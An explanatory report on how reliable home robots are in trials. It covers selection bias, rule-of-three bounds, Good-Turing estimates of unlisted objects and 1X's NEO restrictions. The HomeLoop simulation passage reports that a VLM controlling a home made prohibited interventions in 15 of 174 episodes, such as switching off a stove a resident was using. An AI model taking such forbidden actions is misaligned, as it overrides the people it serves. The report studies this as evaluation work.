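An older system did better by learning each home separately. In *A Mobile Manipulation System for One-Shot Teaching of Complex Tasks in Homes* (Bajracharya, Borders and colleagues, 2019), a person in virtual reality demonstrated each task once in each home. The robot then did each of three tasks, such as fetching a bottle from the refrigerator, ten times in each of two homes. It completed 51 of the 60 runs (85%). The tasks averaged 45 steps, so at that success rate about 99.6% of the steps worked or failed in a way the robot could recover from.

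The nine failures had two kinds of cause. In some, the robot misjudged the position of an object or a handle, so the gripper slipped off. In others, it mistook the scene for a similar one it had learned, such as a partly open cabinet for a closed one. The team had taught the robot both states, so it had confused two listed things. The robot coped with most of the changes the team made deliberately, such as putting obstacles in its path and magnets on the refrigerator, but the team had thought of these changes in advance.

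Newer robots learn from many homes and then work in others without any further teaching. *π0.5* (2025) presents a single model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements of the arms and wheels. The team tested it in three homes that were not in its training data, on tasks such as putting dishes in the sink. The control system has no collision detection. The results are hard to convert into failure rates because the team scored each run by the share of steps completed. A robot that puts half the dishes in the sink scores about 50%, whether it leaves the rest on the counter or breaks them. The paper mentions that unfamiliar drawer handles are a persistent problem and that the robot's arm sometimes hides the spill it should be wiping.

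The same paper offers some indirect evidence about how quickly new homes stop being surprising as training covers more of them. The team trained versions of the model on between 3 and 104 locations and tested them in mock homes. Performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the version trained on 104 did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. This suggests that after about 100 locations, a new home is on average not much harder than a familiar one for these chores. But performance improved more slowly for unseen categories of object than for familiar ones, and an object found in one home in 200 would have little effect on an average over ordinary chores.

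The trials covering the most homes were run by Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure announced in September 2026 that its robots had completed 56% of their trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% without pretraining on the company's recordings of human behaviour. A run counted only if the robot finished the whole task, which is a stricter standard than the step scores in *π0.5*. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these are the company's own results and have not had independent peer review. It gives neither the number of runs nor the causes of the failures, so the other 44% could include both minor faults, such as a badly folded towel, and damage, such as a broken lamp.

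### Which homes and objects get into a trial

Researchers choose the homes and objects for their trials, and their choices tend to leave out the unexpected. For *OK-Robot*, they picked 10 to 20 objects in each room that would fit in the gripper, filtered out those that the software couldn't locate properly, and sent the robot to fetch the rest. Their friends and colleagues hosted the experiments, and people who invite a research robot home may have tidier floors or fewer small children than most.

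The team also measured how much tidiness matters. After the first round in each home, and again after the second, it cleared some of the clutter, moved objects to easier places to reach and kept only those with unambiguous names. Navigation failures fell from 15% to 12% and then 4%, and handling failures from 25% to 16% and then 13%. Clutter, awkward positions and ambiguous names therefore accounted for more than half of these failures. Starting the trial in the tidied rooms would have made the same robot look much more reliable.

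Other trials were selective in different ways. In HomeRobot's apartment test, the object to fetch was always on the detector's list. Figure chose the three tasks (tidying a living room, folding towels and making beds) and trained its robots on them elsewhere. Bajracharya and colleagues changed nothing in the two homes except to remove personal information, but they taught the robot everything it had to do there. None of these trials set out to test what the robot does when a child crawls up to it or a dog lies down on the stairs. The same robots would therefore probably fail more often in ordinary homes than they did in the trials, although newer robots may do better.

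### The same tasks in ten more homes, in simulation

Measuring how much the home itself matters requires repeating the same tasks in many homes, which is expensive with physical robots. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this in simulation. A VLM controls a robot and can also use the home's cameras, sensors and switches. Most of the 20 tasks begin with an alert that could have several causes. For example, a smoke alarm may be due to a pan about to catch fire, a pan already burning, a resident's cooking or a faulty sensor.

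A monitor scores each run with temporal-logic rules much like a shield's, but it doesn't block anything. One rule requires the stove to stay on while a resident is cooking. A shield whose only relevant proposition was `smoke_alarm` couldn't distinguish a resident cooking from a pan on fire.

The team tested Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, in one main house and then in ten other homes. The model attempted each of the 174 usable combinations of home and task once. The table compares its success in the other homes with its success in the main house, weighted to give the same mix of tasks.

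| Kind of task | Combinations | Main house | Ten further homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards, such as fires and leaks | 68 | 70.6% | 47.1% |
| Requests, such as finding glasses | 60 | 66.7% | 40.0% |
| Events at the door | 22 | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| Fall alerts | 18 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Chores | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| All | 174 | 60.3% | 42.0% |

The model also made interventions that the rules prohibit in 15 of the 174 episodes, after making none in the main house. In seven of the eight homes where the team tested the cooking task, the model switched off the stove while the resident was using it. It had left the stove on both times the task was tested in the main house.

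A scripted program with access to the simulator's data had completed all 174 combinations, so the tasks were possible in the new homes. The tasks were also the same as before, so changing the home was enough to produce errors that testing in the main house had not revealed, even though the simulator supplied accurate names for the objects in view. A physical robot would also have to deal with detection errors and with things that no simulator's catalogue contains. However, the test covered one model with one attempt at each combination, so the size of the drop may not apply to other models. ElMallah and colleagues conclude only that such models need testing in many different homes.

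### Bounding an event that never happened

Bajracharya and colleagues report that none of their nine failures was catastrophic. The rule of three shows how much reassurance a result like this provides. Suppose that an event has probability p in each run and that the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing nothing is the solution of

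`(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n`

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 60 runs, the true rate of catastrophic failures could be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence. A robot that does ten tasks a day would then have one every two days. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a team would need about 30,000 runs without a catastrophe, or 100 robots doing ten tasks a day for a month.

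Repeated runs in one home aren't independent, as with calibration homes in conformal prediction, so for dangers that depend on the home, n should be the number of homes. For example, 1,000 safe runs in a home without a dog provide no evidence about dogs on stairs. The approximation 3/n is poor when n is small, so the table uses the exact 95% upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), for how common an event could be, per run or per home, if it never occurred during the trial.

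| Trial | Runs | Limit per run | Homes | Limit per home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bajracharya and colleagues | 60 | 5% | 2 | 78% |
| *OK-Robot* | 171 | 2% | 10 | 26% |
| Liu and colleagues | 17 | 16% | 2 | 78% |
| Figure's Helix 2.5 | – | – | 30 | 10% |

Even Figure's trial could have missed a problem that affects one home in ten. These limits also assume that the team chose its homes at random and would have recognized the problem if it occurred. Neither assumption is reliable for things that nobody listed.

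In the simulated trial, Gemma made no prohibited interventions in 40 episodes in the main house, counting both runs of each task, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 7.5% on the rate. In the ten further homes, the rate was 15 in 174, or 8.6%. The limit applied only to the main house, where all 40 of the earlier episodes took place.

### Estimating the chance of a new kind of object

A kitchen robot whose shield uses four propositions constantly encounters unlisted objects, but most are things like chairs, spoons and cushions, which its designers have had the chance to consider. It is more useful to know how often the robot will encounter a kind of thing that never came up while they were preparing it.

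The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives this probability without requiring anyone to guess what the new things might be. Suppose a team records 2,000 sightings of objects and sorts them into kinds, and 60 of the kinds appear exactly once. The probability that the next sighting belongs to a new kind is approximately

`N₁/N = 60/2,000 = 3%`

where N₁ is the number of kinds seen once and N is the number of sightings. To see why, take the sightings away one at a time and check whether the remaining 1,999 include another of the same kind. In exactly 60 cases they don't, so 60 of the 2,000 sightings would have been new to a team that had collected all the others. If the robot makes another 100 sightings under the same conditions, about three should be of kinds missing from the team's records.

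Repeated sightings in one home can make the estimate too low. If a robot passes the same harp five times, the harp no longer counts as a kind seen once, even though no other home may have one. The team can avoid this by counting each kind at most once per home. Suppose the 2,000 sightings come from 20 homes with 100 kinds in each, and 60 kinds appear in only one home. The next home should contain about 60/20, or three, new kinds.

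The result depends on how finely the team sorts what it sees. If it files mandolines under "kitchen tools", a mandoline won't count as new. Counting single objects would also miss combinations such as the dog on the stairs. The team could count pairs instead, but 100 kinds make 4,950 pairs, so it would need far more sightings.

The estimate also depends on which objects a team leaves out, and these are often the unusual ones. If the team dropped 40 of the 60 single sightings because its software couldn't locate the objects, the estimate would fall from 3% to 20/1,960, or about 1%, even though unexpected objects would be just as common in the home.

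The estimate also doesn't show how many of the new things are dangerous. If one new kind in 50 were a hazard (an invented figure), three new kinds per home would mean a new hazard in about one home in 17. Nobody seems to have measured that fraction. The counts are easier to get, and some may already exist. *OK-Robot* includes details of all its home experiments, so someone could try the calculation for objects that fit in the robot's gripper.

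### Restrictions on a robot for sale

Companies that sell home robots could collect far more of this evidence than any research team. The American company 1X opened pre-orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025. Nearly a year later, Market Business News still described US deliveries as a company plan for 2026. *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech site SMARTmania, says that the factory in California is already producing robots but refers to the first owners in the future tense. There is no sign yet of a public record from customers' homes.

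NEO is 168 centimetres tall and weighs 30 kilograms, and 1X plans three restrictions that bear on unlisted things.

- **Blocked tasks.** The robot will not cook at all at first, and early owners will get one that can do only basic chores by itself.
- **No-go rooms.** Owners can mark places that the robot must not enter, such as a bedroom or bathroom.
- **Remote experts.** For a task the robot hasn't learned, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee in the United States controls it through a virtual-reality headset.

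The ban on cooking is a default-deny policy for a whole kind of task, so it rules out handling a pan of hot oil without anyone having to list the ways hot oil can hurt people. But 1X's videos show NEO putting dishes away, a task that could involve a mandoline slicer. Enforcing a no-go room requires only a proposition about the robot's position, which is much easier to set correctly than one about an object.

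A remote expert can recognize a slicer, but only during a session that the owner has scheduled and then approved by voice or phone. The expert won't be watching when a toddler crawls up during an ordinary chore. 1X also promises to blur people in the expert's view, which protects their privacy but may make it harder to see what a child is holding. Human control doesn't remove physical risks either. SMARTmania describes an early demonstration for journalists in which a person controlled all the robot's movements. The robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the refrigerator and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

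1X doesn't appear to have published failure counts for NEO. Once customers have their robots, the number of expert sessions per home per month would be a rough measure of how often homes require more than the robot has learned, since each session is for a task that somebody judged the robot couldn't do alone.

### What trials leave out of their records

Calculating a rate also requires knowing how long the robots worked, which industrial trials record better. Market Business News reports that BMW gave a total of about 1,250 operating hours for its ten-month factory pilot of an earlier Figure robot. If home trials reported their operating hours too, a count of unlisted objects could be converted into a rate per hour.

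In trials with older people, counts of completed sessions can leave out a robot's failures. *Co-STAR* (2026) describes a robot that leads mental exercises for people with dementia. The robot spent a week in nine homes and completed 31 sessions, an average of 3.44 per person. According to the paper, technical issues, rather than lack of motivation, often kept people from using it more. The total excludes any session that a fault prevented from starting, so it doesn't measure how often the robot failed.

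*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) argues that short trials rarely expose gaps in reliability. It recommends that teams plan from the outset to log how long the robot takes to recover from errors, as well as the errors themselves, such as missed docking attempts, network failures and clock drift. A team that followed this advice exactly would still have no record of encounters with unlisted objects, because these errors are all faults in the robot and such encounters involve no fault.

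Researchers have already run long deployments without recording how often the unexpected occurs. *Enhancing the Ambient Assisted Living Capabilities with a Mobile Robot* (Gomez-Donoso, Escalona and colleagues, 2019) mentions a study that placed more than 70 robots in people's homes for six months at a time, or about 35 robot-years in total. The paper cites the study for its findings on acceptance, which were that users' opinions of the robots fell at first and later rose.

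Their own system comes closer to what is needed. A Pepper robot roams the home looking for hazards that ceiling cameras miss because they are small, hidden or moving, such as knives, a dog or a robot vacuum cleaner. One program groups depth points into obstacles without naming them, while another looks for listed objects in the camera image. If the robot saved a picture of every obstacle that the second program couldn't name, a person could later sort the pictures by kind. At five seconds each, 2,000 pictures would take less than three hours. The person would also have to check a sample of the named objects, in case some names were wrong.
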